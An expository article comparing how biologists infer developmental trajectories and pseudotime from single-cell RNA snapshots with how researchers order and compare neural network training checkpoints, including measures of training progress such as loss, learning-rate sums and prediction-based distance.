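# Inferring developmental trajectories from single-cell snapshots and from neural network training checkpoints

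## What do a cell snapshot and a training checkpoint record?

Trajectory inference is the attempt to reconstruct how individual cells change over time from measurements taken only once per cell. The standard way of measuring a cell's activity destroys the cell, so a researcher studying how a stem cell becomes a neuron has only samples of other cells at various stages. People who study how artificial neural networks learn face a problem that looks similar, because a training run takes many thousands of small steps and usually only a handful of copies of the network are saved. Some of them have adopted the biologists' vocabulary, and a few have used their tools.

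### One cell, one row of counts

The cells of a body share the same genes but use different ones at different times. To use a gene, a cell copies it into messenger RNA (mRNA), so counting the mRNA from each gene gives a rough picture of what the cell is doing. Single-cell RNA sequencing does this separately for each cell. *Advancements in single-cell RNA sequencing and spatial transcriptomics* explains that laboratories first isolate the cells, typically by enclosing each one in its own capsule or by sorting them in a flow cytometer, and then amplify and sequence each cell's RNA independently. The first such data appeared in 2009 and came from a single cell of an early mouse embryo. *Immune Cell Dynamics Unfolded by Single-Cell Technologies* reports that experiments have since grown from hundreds of cells to tens of thousands.

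The result is one table for each sampling time, with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Each entry is the number of mRNA reads from one gene in one cell. *Trajectory inference for a branching SDE model of cell differentiation* (Ventre, Forrow and colleagues, 2026) gives typical dimensions of 1,000 to 10,000 cells by about 10,000 genes. A cell's state is its row of about 10,000 numbers, which is a point in a space with one axis per gene.

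The measured state of a cell is incomplete. The machine picks up only a fraction of the cell's mRNA, which adds noise, and mRNA is only one influence on what a cell becomes. In *Towards a mathematical framework for modelling cell fate dynamics*, Vittadello, Diaz and colleagues (2025) list others, including proteins, metabolites, the physical arrangement of the DNA and the cell's surroundings. Anything that affects a cell's future but is missing from the measured state is a hidden variable. Vittadello and colleagues also report that biologists have no agreed definition of a cell type, or of how a type differs from a state.

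Most genome-wide methods for measuring a cell's RNA break the cell open and kill it, so the same cell cannot be measured again. The method in *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells* is an exception. With a destructive method, a laboratory that samples a culture on Monday and again on Tuesday gets two tables with no cell in common. Cells also do not develop in step, so Monday's table will usually contain some that have barely started and others that are nearly finished. A single snapshot is informative about the process only because of this variation.

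Biologists often picture that process with Conrad Waddington's epigenetic landscape, which *From genes to patterns* (Kadiyala, Sprinzak and colleagues, 2025) describes as a hilly slope with a cell as a ball rolling down it. Where a valley forks, the ball takes one branch, just as a developing cell commits to one fate.

### Three cells on a line

A small example is enough to define the remaining terms. Suppose a cell's state is a single number, the activity of one gene. At noon a population has three cells, with states 0, 1 and 2. At one o'clock it has three cells, with states 1, 2 and 3. Assume that no cell divided or died, so these are the same three cells, but nobody recorded which is which.

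The set of positions at one time, with no record of who came from where, is the marginal at that time. The noon marginal puts a third of the population at each of 0, 1 and 2, and the later one puts a third at each of 1, 2 and 3. A coupling is a table of how much of each later state descends from each earlier state. Here are two couplings that fit both marginals exactly:

| State at noon | State at one o'clock, pairing A | State at one o'clock, pairing B |
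|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |

In pairing A every cell moves up by 1, while in pairing B one cell moves up by 3 and the other two end where they began. A coupling can also split the population at one state among several later states, as long as the totals match the two marginals.

Drift is the average direction and speed of change at a given state, and diffusion is the random part of the change. One cell at each state is not enough to separate the two, so we assume that the drift is the same everywhere on the line. Both pairings then give a drift of 1 per hour, because the average position rises from 1 to 2 however the cells are paired. The pairings differ in how much the individual moves vary around that average. In A, every move equals the average. In B, the moves of 3, 0 and 0 differ from it by 2, −1 and −1, so the variance is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. The same two marginals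 are therefore consistent with both steady and noisy movement.

Ventre and colleagues write the general version as a stochastic differential equation, a rule for motion with a random component:

dX = −∇Ψ(t, X) dt + √τ dB

X is the state of the cell, and Ψ is a potential, like height in Waddington's landscape. The drift, −∇Ψ, points in the steepest downhill direction. The term dB adds random noise, and the diffusivity τ sets its strength. If the drift is constant, the variance of a cell's displacement grows by τ per unit of time, so pairing A corresponds to τ = 0 and pairing B to τ = 2.

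Pairing B can also arise without chance, if the cells differ in some hidden variable. If the cells move smoothly, the one that travels from 0 to 3 has to pass the other two. When it reaches the same position as one of them, the two cells have the same measured state. If that state alone determined their drift, they would move together from then on. Because they separate instead, something outside the measured state must distinguish them.

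Real samples are harder to interpret because measuring cells kills them. A later sample therefore contains other cells from the population, which stand in for the descendants of the first. Cells also divide and die at different rates, so a state may gain cells because others are moving into it or because the cells already there are multiplying. Ventre and colleagues point out that existing methods cannot tell these apart without prior knowledge of the growth rates.

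### A network saved at intervals

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training begins from random weights and lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its task. For a language model the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. At each step the training program draws a batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

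new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on this batch)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The batch is a sample of the data, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient on the full dataset.

This is close to the equation for the cell. The state is now the vector of weights, the loss takes the place of Ψ, and the choice of batch supplies the randomness. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, make the comparison explicitly: they treat training as a stochastic dynamical system with the loss as its governing potential, and they cite Waddington. But a researcher with the network and its data can compute the loss, and its slope, at any saved point. For cells the potential is a hypothesis. Vittadello and colleagues think it a restrictive one, because repeating processes such as the cell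 cycle fit badly into a landscape. (A ball that only rolls downhill never returns to where it started.)

The match is also imperfect for neural networks. Many models, including the ones described next, are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. As a result, the weights don't follow the direction of steepest descent. Because those averages affect the next step, a checkpoint that contains only the weights leaves out a hidden variable.

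A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given training step. A convenient example is Pythia, a public suite of language models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for research on training. It has 16 models, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with each size trained on two versions of the text. A full run takes 143,000 steps and covers about 300 billion tokens, in batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The developers saved each model at initialisation, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. Each model therefore has 154 checkpoints, far more than any comparable suite offered at the time, but these cover only about one step in a thousand. Between two neighbouring late checkpoints, the model processes more than two billion tokens. All the models received their data in the same order, and Biderman and colleagues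 released tools that rebuild the exact sequence of batches, so researchers can recover what a model was trained on between checkpoints.

### The same individual, or another one

Cell samples taken at different times contain different cells, whereas checkpoints record the same network repeatedly. In the terms of the example, a biologist has well-populated marginals but no coupling. The owner of a training run knows the coupling, because the copy at step 2,000 came from the copy at step 1,000, but each marginal is a single point.

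Checkpoints from one training run reveal little about the range of paths that training could have taken. Seeing that range requires training the network again, and the Pythia suite now includes such repeats. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes nine runs from different random seeds alongside the main release. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. Nine runs are few compared with several thousand cells, but each run has its own labelled series of checkpoints, so researchers don't have to infer which late network grew from which early one, as they must with cells.

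A checkpoint also survives measurement, so anyone can load it and apply a test that did not exist when the model was trained. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) computed a new set of quantities from the saved checkpoints of a small language model that Hoogland and colleagues had trained for their own study. Sequencing a cell destroys it and leaves one row of data, so no one can take new measurements of that cell later.

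### What plays the part of the cell?

The discussion so far assumes that the whole network is what develops. Published work has treated at least four different objects as the equivalent of a cell, and the records track the same object over time for only some of them.

One candidate for the counterpart of a cell is the training run itself. In the talk *Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks* (2024), Hoogland describes a network that passes from an initial "pluripotent" state to a final "differentiated" form. In their paper, Hoogland and colleagues estimate at successive checkpoints how much the weights can vary without changing the loss. Plateaus in that curve divide the training of their language model into five stages, and they find similar divisions in runs from other seeds. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) follows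 many networks at once and represents each network's state by its predictions. Each run is a dated series of copies, so we know which network every checkpoint came from. A training run is arguably more like an embryo than a cell, and Waddington himself meant the marble in his landscape to represent the whole embryo. *On phenotypic variation and Waddington's Landscape*, an invited talk to the American Physical Society (APS), attributes the reading of the marble as a single cell to Francis Crick.

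Hidden units, the small computing elements inside a network, are a better match for cells in number, because one network contains many of them. In *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with three layers of 64 units for 300 epochs, or passes through the data. They defined a unit's state as its responses to a fixed set of images. Their method measures the similarity between any two units in the same epoch and between a unit and itself in different epochs, and sets every other similarity to zero. It can compare a unit with itself across epochs because each unit keeps its place in the network throughout training.

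In *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023) show how useful that number is. Their network has a hidden layer of 100 "memories", each viewable as an image. In one regime, the memories all come to resemble a 1 early in training and then split, group by group, into other digits. In one simulation, the memories that end as 3s and those that end as 5s are identical up to epoch 1,800. No snapshot from before that point could separate the two groups, but the record of the run does, because each memory has its own row. To trace cells in the same way, a biologist would need a permanent label on each one.

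A unit's number identifies its position in the network, but the unit's function can change. Gigante and colleagues saw this when they switched a network from one task to another. Unit 17 in one run also has no special relation to unit 17 in a run with a different seed.

Wang and colleagues treat a token in its context as the cell. The counterpart of its gene expression profile is a list of 16 "susceptibilities", one for each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. A susceptibility measures how the loss on that token varies together with the overall loss under small random changes to the head's weights. The researchers computed these lists at several points in a run of 50,000 steps and drew two-dimensional maps of them. The same fixed list of sequences goes through every checkpoint, so each one can be followed through training.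 Unlike a developing cell, the text itself never changes, and its profile changes only because the network does.

Identity has to be inferred only for learned features. A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that researchers treat as one unit of representation. They usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites the activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. If they train one autoencoder per checkpoint, each dictionary has its own numbering, so feature 300 at one step is unrelated to feature 300 at the next. Matching the dictionaries afterwards is error-prone because autoencoders trained from different seeds learn partly different features, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Read Out*. They instead use a crosscoder, a single dictionary fitted to all the checkpoints together. They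 fitted theirs to the weights of the network's output layer at 32 checkpoints, while *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports crosscoders trained across checkpoints of a Pythia model. Each feature then has one number for the whole run, though its direction and strength may differ from step to step. This continuity comes from the way the dictionary is built, so researchers need separate evidence that the number refers to one persisting thing in the network, much as a biologist needs evidence that one of Monday's cells resembles the ancestor of one of Tuesday's.

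## How are cells put in order when nobody timed them?

Because the cells in a snapshot are at different stages, biologists can try to put them in order by comparing their gene expression. If cell B's expression is intermediate between that of cell A and cell C, B is probably between them in development too. A cell's pseudotime is the number a method assigns to its position in this order. *Pseudo-temporal ordering of individual cells reveals dynamics and regulators of cell fate* (Trapnell, Cacchiarelli and colleagues, 2014) brought the idea to single-cell RNA sequencing with a program called Monocle.

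### The steps of an analysis

The analysis usually begins by reducing the dimension of the data, because noise in uninformative genes can hide the differences that matter. Analysts keep the most variable genes and summarise them with a few axes, each a combination of genes. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the directions along which the cells differ most. *Reconstruction of epithelial transcriptional trajectories reveals heterogeneous progression and early therapy-resistance programs*, a study of early ovarian cancer, keeps 2,000 genes and then four principal components.

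The next step is to build a neighbour graph, which links each cell to the cells most similar to it, often the nearest 15 or so. Similarity is a reliable measure only between cells that are close together. If development follows a curved path through the space of gene expression, the straight line between an early cell and a late one may pass through states that no cell occupies. Most methods therefore calculate longer distances from the short links.

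The analyst then chooses a root, the cell or group of cells where the process is assumed to begin, and measures how far every other cell lies from it along the graph. *Single cell transcriptomics of human epidermis identifies basal stem cell transition states* uses the simplest measure, the shortest path from the root. Finally, the method searches for branches, where one population splits into two or more fates. Programs differ most in how they determine the shape of the trajectory, and some merge or skip steps.

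### Trees, walks, curves and maps

The original Monocle joins the cells with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every cell with the smallest total length. The longest path through the tree becomes the main trajectory. Because this path runs through individual cells, a few noisy cells can reroute it. Street, Risso and colleagues (2018), in *Slingshot*, reordered 212 human muscle precursor cells on 50 random subsamples and found Monocle the least stable of the methods they compared. *Fast and accurate single-cell RNA-seq analysis by clustering of transcript-compatibility counts* reports a similar weakness in a spanning tree drawn through the 271 cells of the original Monocle data with a different measure of similarity. The longest path through that tree showed no clear pattern of differentiation.

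*Reversed graph embedding resolves complex single-cell trajectories* (Qiu, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced Monocle 2, which instead fits a "principal graph", a branching skeleton that runs through the middle of the cells. Monocle 2 finds branches without being told how many to expect, and it often finds too many. When Street and colleagues simulated data with two lineages, it reported four or more in 80.3% of the data sets. Adding cells made this worse, and above 360 cells it never found the right number. *Single-cell genomics to understand disease pathogenesis* (Nomura, 2020) describes Monocle 3, which first places the cells on a low-dimensional map with a method called UMAP, then groups neighbouring cells and connects the groups. Its trajectories therefore depend on how UMAP arranges the cells.

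Diffusion pseudotime does without a tree. Haghverdi, Büttner and colleagues, in *Diffusion pseudotime robustly reconstructs lineage branching*, define it through random walks, in which an imaginary walker steps from cell to cell and prefers similar ones. The distance between cells x and y is

dpt(x, y) = √( Σ_z [M(x, z) − M(y, z)]² / φ₀(z) )

M(x, z) = Σ_t [Tᵗ(x, z) − φ₀(z)], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

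Here Tᵗ(x, z) is the probability that a random walk starting at x is at z after t steps, and φ₀(z) is the share of time a very long walk spends at z. M(x, z) is therefore the expected number of extra visits to z due to starting at x. Two cells are close if walks from them produce similar patterns of extra visits.

Take three cells in a row, A, B and C. At each step the walker stays put with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to a neighbour, so from B it goes to A or C with probability 1/4 each. In the long run it spends 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 of its time at the three cells. A walker from A is at A with probability 1/2 after one step, 3/8 after two and 5/16 after three. The excess over 1/4 is 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16, which adds up to 1/2. Doing the same for every pair gives these extra visits:

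| Start of walk | Extra visits to A | Extra visits to B | Extra visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The formula then gives dpt(A, B) = √2 and dpt(A, C) = √8, so C is twice as far from A as B is. With A as the root and the largest value rescaled to 1, the pseudotimes of A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 1.

The sum covers walks of every length, so one false link affects it less than it would a shortest path, where the link can act as a shortcut. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) also shows that longer walks contribute more to the total, so the broad layout of the data matters more than local detail.

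To find a fork, Haghverdi and colleagues compare each cell's distance from the root with its distance from the cell farthest from the root. On the way to the fork, cells get farther from the root and closer to that farthest cell. On the other branch they get farther from both, so the fork is where the pattern changes. The team tested the ordering on 2,717 mouse stem cells collected on days 0, 2, 4 and 7. Its agreement with the collection days was 0.78, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for an earlier method, Wanderlust. The branch detection did less well in simulations by Street and colleagues, where it failed to assign an average of 44.1% of cells to a branch at the main fork.

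Slingshot, developed by Street and colleagues, first finds how the trajectory branches and then places cells along it. It draws a spanning tree between clusters of cells, so single noisy cells have little influence. The distance between two clusters accounts for their spread, which makes two elongated clusters lying end to end count as close. Slingshot then fits a smooth "principal curve" along each lineage. It projects each cell onto the nearest point of the curve, takes the length of the curve up to that point as the cell's pseudotime, redraws the curve through the average position of cells at each pseudotime, and repeats until the curve stops moving. Where lineages share cells, Slingshot pulls their curves together, so a cell before a fork gets nearly the same pseudotime on each curve.

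On 616 cells from the lining of the mouse nose, Slingshot found three lineages and put their two forks in an order that experiments later confirmed. On the same data, diffusion pseudotime found nine lineages and Monocle 2 found two. Slingshot's developers made these comparisons. Slingshot's tree also depends on how the cells are clustered. With three clusters it often missed a simulated fork, and with too many it began to find false ones.

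PAGA (Wolf, Hamey and colleagues, 2019) also starts from groups of cells but does not assume that they are all connected. It counts the neighbour links between two groups and divides by the number that random linking would produce. If chance would give 200 links and there are only 3, the analyst can discard the connection as noise. The resulting map can contain loops and disconnected regions. PAGA orders cells within a region by diffusion pseudotime and assigns an infinite distance between cells in different regions.

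### Three numbers for one cell

Suppose 100 cells lie along a path with no branches, and 80 of them are in the first half. A cell at the midpoint has a pseudotime of 0.5 if pseudotime is measured by distance along the path, and 0.8 if it is measured by rank, because 80% of the cells come before it.

Neither number is a time in hours. Suppose we know from other evidence that the whole process takes ten days. The cell is at day 5 if cells change at a constant speed along the path. It is at day 8 if cells enter the process at a steady rate, none of them divides or dies, and the laboratory samples all stages equally, because slow stretches then hold proportionally more cells. If the laboratory oversampled early cells, both answers could be wrong. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* states the sampling condition when it explains how to read crowded stretches as states in which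 cells linger. Haghverdi and colleagues also read them that way, but they caution that crowding alone does not establish a steady state.

Even distance-based methods can scale pseudotime differently. *EntroPath* (2026) defines a pseudotime from 0 to 1 that, in the limit of short walks, is proportional to the square of the distance from the root, so a cell at half the maximum distance gets 0.25. A gene that seems to switch on early under one method can therefore seem to switch on late under another, even when both put the cells in the same order.

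*Reconstructing complex lineage trees from scRNA-seq data using MERLoT* notes that pseudotimes on separate branches are not comparable, so 0.7 on the way to a neuron and 0.7 on the way to a support cell need not refer to the same moment. Repeating processes are also hard to order, because a cell that has completed one more round of a cycle may look the same as one that has not. *Oscillatory differentiation dynamics fundamentally restricts the resolution of pseudotime reconstruction algorithms* treats this as a basic limit on pseudotime methods.

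Real collection times are not always the better guide, however, because cells collected at the same time can be at different stages of development. *scTimeBench*, a platform for comparing methods on cells sampled at several times, tested how well methods recover known relations between cell types when given either the collection time or a pseudotime. The methods did better with pseudotime overall, but on one data set they sometimes did better with collection time.

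### An order without a process

Any set of points has a minimum spanning tree, and any tree has a longest path, so a method that relies on them will return an order even for cells with no developmental connection. Wolf and colleagues demonstrated this problem in blood cells by restoring a cluster that Monocle 2's developers had left out of their main example. The shape of the Monocle 2 trajectory changed substantially, whereas PAGA marked the cluster as disconnected and left the rest of its map unchanged.

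PAGA's check is an improvement, but it tests only whether cells of intermediate appearance exist. Cells under different levels of stress could form a continuous band and pass the check without any of them developing into another. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that links in their maps do not always correspond to real transitions. The links also depend on sampling. In three data sets of blood formation, PAGA connected basophils, a type of white blood cell, to one set of ancestors in the first, to another set in the second, and to both in the third and largest, which had 44,802 cells.

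### The choice of root

The distance from A to C is the same as the distance from C to A, so the data used for pseudotime contain the order of the cells but not its direction. The direction comes from the root. If an analyst puts the root at the wrong end of the 100-cell path, the midpoint cell moves from rank 0.8 to rank 0.2, and every gene that rises during development appears to fall. If the root is in the middle, Slingshot would split the single path into two lineages going in opposite directions, and a method that reports only distance would give the same pseudotime to cells equally far from the root on opposite sides.

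Street and colleagues observed that every existing method assumed, openly or not, that the user could identify the start of the trajectory. *Therapeutic pressure drives the evolution of a protective ecotype*, a study of prostate cancer, picked the start by hand from prior biological knowledge. *Single‐Cell Dissection Reveals Immune Dysregulation*, on patients after cell therapy, used CytoTRACE, which uses RNA diversity to find the least specialised cells. Starting from those cells suits normal development but can fail in disease. *Temporal Single-Nucleus Transcriptomics Defines PPARα/CPT1A-Associated Metabolic Reprogramming During Proximal Tubular Injury* follows kidney cells through damage and repair, and it starts from mature cells because these were common in uninjured kidneys. Starting from the least specialised cells would probably have reversed part of that sequence.

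Street and colleagues recommend naming a starting cluster instead of a single cell, because missing counts can make one cell look like something it isn't. Haghverdi and colleagues allow several roots and average over them. These precautions make the result less sensitive to one odd cell, but they don't help if the biologist has the direction wrong.

### Testing genes against an order they created

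After ordering the cells, researchers usually ask which genes change along the trajectory. Most test each gene against the pseudotime and report a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the gene had no relation to the process. This is a problem because they computed the pseudotime from the same genes.

Suppose 1,000 identical cells have 100 genes whose counts vary purely by chance, and the cells are ordered by the average of those genes, each scaled to vary equally. Each gene makes up one-hundredth of the average, so its expected correlation with the order is 1/√100 = 0.1. For a gene unrelated to the order, the correlation across 1,000 cells would typically be only about 0.03 from zero. A typical gene here is therefore more than three standard errors from zero and gets a p-value of about 0.002, which a valid test would give to only about one in 600 unrelated genes. Collecting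 more cells makes the error worse. With 10,000 cells, the same gene would be ten standard errors from zero.

This sequence of steps is common. The cell-therapy study selected highly variable genes, built its trajectory from them with Monocle 2, and then searched for genes whose expression changes at the forks. *Integration of imaging-based and sequencing-based spatial omics mapping* describes a similar sequence with Monocle 3. A gene that helped to place a fork can therefore appear in the list of genes that change there. A gene with a strong, real trend will still pass a stricter test, so not every gene on such a list is a false positive. The p-values are least trustworthy for genes with weak trends.

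Ordering one half of the cells and testing the other half doesn't solve the problem, because the second half also needs pseudotimes, and these come from its own gene counts. Leaving each gene out of the ordering before testing it works in the example above, where the genes are independent. In real data, genes often vary together for reasons unrelated to development, such as cell size, so the remaining genes still carry some of the tested gene's noise.

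Another option is to split the counts. The analyst assigns each RNA read at random to one of two tables, orders the cells with the first and tests genes on the second. If the noise in each count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counting independent events, the noise in the two tables is independent and the p-values are valid. But each table has fewer reads, and if the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, some dependence between the tables remains.

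An experiment avoids this problem. Nomura describes a study of heart failure in which Monocle separated heart muscle cells that adapt to high pressure from those that fail. The gene p53, which is involved in the response to DNA damage, was active where the two paths split. The researchers then bred mice without p53 in their heart muscle cells and showed that failing cells need p53 to form.

### How sure is the order, and does it match another sample?

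Most programs report one pseudotime per cell with no margin of error. Street and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which lineage a cell belongs to from uncertainty about its position along that lineage, and they suggest estimating both by repeating the whole analysis on resampled cells. This is feasible for a fast method, but each repetition has to include the clustering and the choice of root. Resampling doesn't correct the p-values, because each repetition still uses the same genes to order the cells and to test for change along that order.

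For doubt about lineages there is also a more direct calculation. *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-seq Data Analysis* (2025) describes how the program Palantir adds a direction to the random walk, using a pseudotime computed beforehand. If the walk stops whenever it reaches a final cell type, the probability of ending at each type is

F = (I − Q)⁻¹ S

where Q holds the step probabilities among unfinished cells, S those from unfinished to final cells, and I is the identity matrix. A cell near a fork might get 0.6 for one fate and 0.4 for the other. These probabilities describe the walk on the graph, and a wrong root would carry over into them.

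Researchers also run two methods and compare the results. The kidney study did this with Monocle 3 and Slingshot, rescaling Slingshot's pseudotimes to run from 0 to 1. The study called the comparison a robustness check rather than independent validation, because both programs used the same cells on the same map.

Rescaling is riskier when comparing samples. Suppose healthy cells complete a process and diseased cells stall halfway. If pseudotime is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in each sample, the stalled cells get a value of 1 and line up with fully developed healthy ones. It is better to match cells by their gene expression and stretch one pseudotime axis to fit the other, keeping the cells in order. The alignment must also be able to leave part of a trajectory unmatched, or it will match the second half of the healthy trajectory to diseased cells that never got that far.

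## Which clock should order the states of a network in training?

Biologists need pseudotime because they don't know how far each cell had developed when they sampled it. Training checkpoints have step numbers, so their order within a run is certain. But the step number is a poor guide for comparing runs, because two networks can be at very different stages after the same number of steps.

### Why equal steps are not equal progress

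The effect of a training step depends on the settings of the run. The Pythia models process about two million tokens per step, so a run with half that batch size has processed half as much text by step 5,000. A higher learning rate makes each parameter update larger, and a larger model may learn more from the same text. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) rejects step counts as a way to compare training methods, because entrants could redefine what a step is, and uses elapsed time on standard hardware instead. Elapsed time works for comparing methods, but it describes the network's state poorly because it depends on the machine and its workload, as *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) notes.

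*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, by Jialin Mao and colleagues, gives the example of two runs that pass through exactly the same states, one twice as fast as the other. Comparing them step by step would show a difference even though their paths are identical. To see that the paths match, researchers need a measure of progress other than the step count.

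### The candidates

| Clock | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Number of weight updates | Batch size and learning rate change what a step does |
| Tokens seen | Amount of text processed | Models of different sizes learn different amounts from the same text |
| Logarithm of steps | Number of doublings of the step count | Has the same weaknesses as steps |
| Summed learning rate | Total of the learning rates of all steps so far | Ignores noise, and fits Adam badly |
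| Loss | Error on a fixed set of data | Can stand still or rise |
| Distance moved | Change in the weights or in the predictions | Weights of different networks are not comparable |
| Local learning coefficient | How quickly the region of low loss around the weights shrinks as the loss limit tightens | Can rise and fall |

Steps, tokens, log steps and summed learning rate all increase throughout a run, so they put its checkpoints in the same order and differ only in spacing, much as rank and distance pseudotime do for cells on one path. Loss, distance from the starting point and the local learning coefficient can both rise and fall during a run, so they can also change the order.

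On a logarithmic clock, the interval from step 1,000 to step 2,000 is as long as the one from 50,000 to 100,000. This suits training because change usually slows as a run goes on. It also turns a constant ratio of speeds into a constant shift. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, trained networks on an artificial language in which a model could infer some facts from simple statistics of the text and others only from more complex ones. Among the facts learned early, those that required the complex statistics took about 4.3 times as many steps as the others, a shift of 2.1 in log₂ steps.

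The summed learning rate comes from treating training as continuous motion down the loss. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.1 and 2,000 steps at 0.05 both add up to 100, so the two runs should follow nearly the same path. However, the noise does not add up in the same way. The variance that each step contributes is proportional to the square of the learning rate, and the sum of the squares is 10 for the first run and 5 for the second. The runs have had the same amount of drift, but the first has had twice as much diffusion. *UTA* (2026) derives a bound with both parts:

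dE/dt ≤ −2νηE + ½αη²

E is the expected error, η the learning rate, ν a constant that sets how fast the error shrinks, and α the strength of the noise. With Adam, the length of a step also depends on past gradients, so two runs with the same summed learning rate may have moved by very different amounts.

Some theorists adjust this clock for the shape of the loss. The "intrinsic time" in *How Data Augmentation affects Optimization for Linear Regression* (2020) grows at each step by the learning rate multiplied by the smallest curvature of the loss. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) tested a clock of the same name on an image classifier and a language model, using several optimisers. After the first fifth of a run, the clock's value had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the final training loss, compared with 0.78 for the training loss at that point. The clock also predicted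 the decline of the loss no better than the step count did.

Loss is an attractive clock because it measures what the network has achieved. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that a language model's loss predicts its performance on other tasks regardless of model or dataset size. On some tasks, performance rose above chance only once the loss had fallen below a threshold. But a network can change while its loss is flat. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found that attention patterns improved during a plateau, before the loss dropped sharply.

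Distance can mean the length of the path travelled or the straight-line distance from the start, but only the path length is certain never to decrease. Distances between weights are of little use for comparing different networks, because networks with different architectures have different sets of weights. Even within one architecture, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but leaves every output the same. Comparing predictions avoids both problems, since any two networks can classify the same images.

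### Same order by steps, different order by loss

Suppose two runs each learn skill A by step 2,000 and skill B by step 4,000, and a researcher measures both runs' loss on the same held-out text.

| Step | Loss in run 1 | Loss in run 2 | Skills present in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.5 | None |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 2.4 | A |
| 3,000 | 2.8 | 2.5 | A |
| 4,000 | 2.7 | 2.6 | A and B |

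In run 1 the loss falls throughout, so ordering states from high loss to low loss also puts A before B. In run 2, A appears at a loss of 2.4 and B at 2.6, so the same ordering puts B first. Loss can reverse the order within a run only if it rises, as it does in run 2 after step 2,000. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports such a rise late in training, especially in larger models, which did worse on held-out data while still improving on their training data.

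Sorting the checkpoints of both runs together by loss creates another error. Both skills are present at losses of 2.7 and 2.6, but only A is present at 2.5 and 2.4. The combined series therefore appears to show networks learning B and then losing it, which happened in neither run. If the clock is the lowest loss reached so far, it never runs backwards, but in run 2 it gives A and B the same time, 2.4. The training loss may keep the right order if it is still falling, but it is hard to compare between runs that use different data.

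### Progress measured by predictions

Mao and colleagues built a clock from predictions and tested it on an unusually wide range of networks. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The networks included fully connected, convolutional and transformer designs with 0.3 million to 43.9 million weights. They also varied the optimiser, batch size, learning rate, regularisation and treatment of the images, and used ten random seeds. They saved each run at about 70 points, which gave 151,407 network states after they removed runs with numerical failures. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, added 792 states.

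They describe each state by the probabilities that the network assigns to the ten classes for every training image. To compare two networks P and Q, they use the Bhattacharyya distance:

d(P, Q) = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √( pₙ(c) qₙ(c) )

N is the number of images, and pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that the two networks give to class c for image n. Identical predictions have a distance of 0. With two classes, if one network gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the other gives 1 and 0, the inner sum is √0.5, or about 0.71, and the distance is about 0.35.

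The clock starts at "ignorance", which gives every class the same probability, and ends at "truth", which gives the correct class a probability of 1. The distance from a network to truth is exactly half its usual training loss. Mao and colleagues draw the shortest path from ignorance to truth, using a geometry in which the square roots of the probabilities are coordinates on a sphere. A network's progress is the position, from 0 to 1, of the nearest point on this path.

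With one image and two classes, the sphere reduces to an arc of a circle, with ignorance at 45° and truth at 0°. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.75 is at 30°, because the cosine of 30° is √0.75. It has covered 15 of the 45 degrees, so its progress is 1/3. With many images, a network on the shortest path would improve on all of them at the same rate. Real networks leave this path because they learn some images before others. Mao and colleagues interpolate between checkpoints and compare runs at equal progress, which removes differences in speed.

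The predictions on CIFAR-10 have 450,000 dimensions, but three dimensions captured 76% of what the team calls "explained stress", a measure similar to explained variance. Fifty dimensions captured 98%. Three dimensions captured 84% on ImageNet and 63% for the CIFAR-10 test images, which the networks had not trained on. (These are not quite ordinary spatial dimensions, because one of the three main axes for the CIFAR-10 training images subtracts from the squared distance instead of adding to it.)

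Architecture accounted for most of the differences between paths, followed by the optimiser and batch size, while the starting weights had little effect. A large residual network, a common type of image classifier, followed nearly the same path as a small one but got farther along it in the same number of steps. Networks first trained on random labels started far from ignorance but soon joined the usual path. Mao and colleagues conclude that training is inherently low-dimensional, and attribute this to the structure of typical data and to most networks starting near ignorance. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues from simpler, linear networks that the task itself is the cause.

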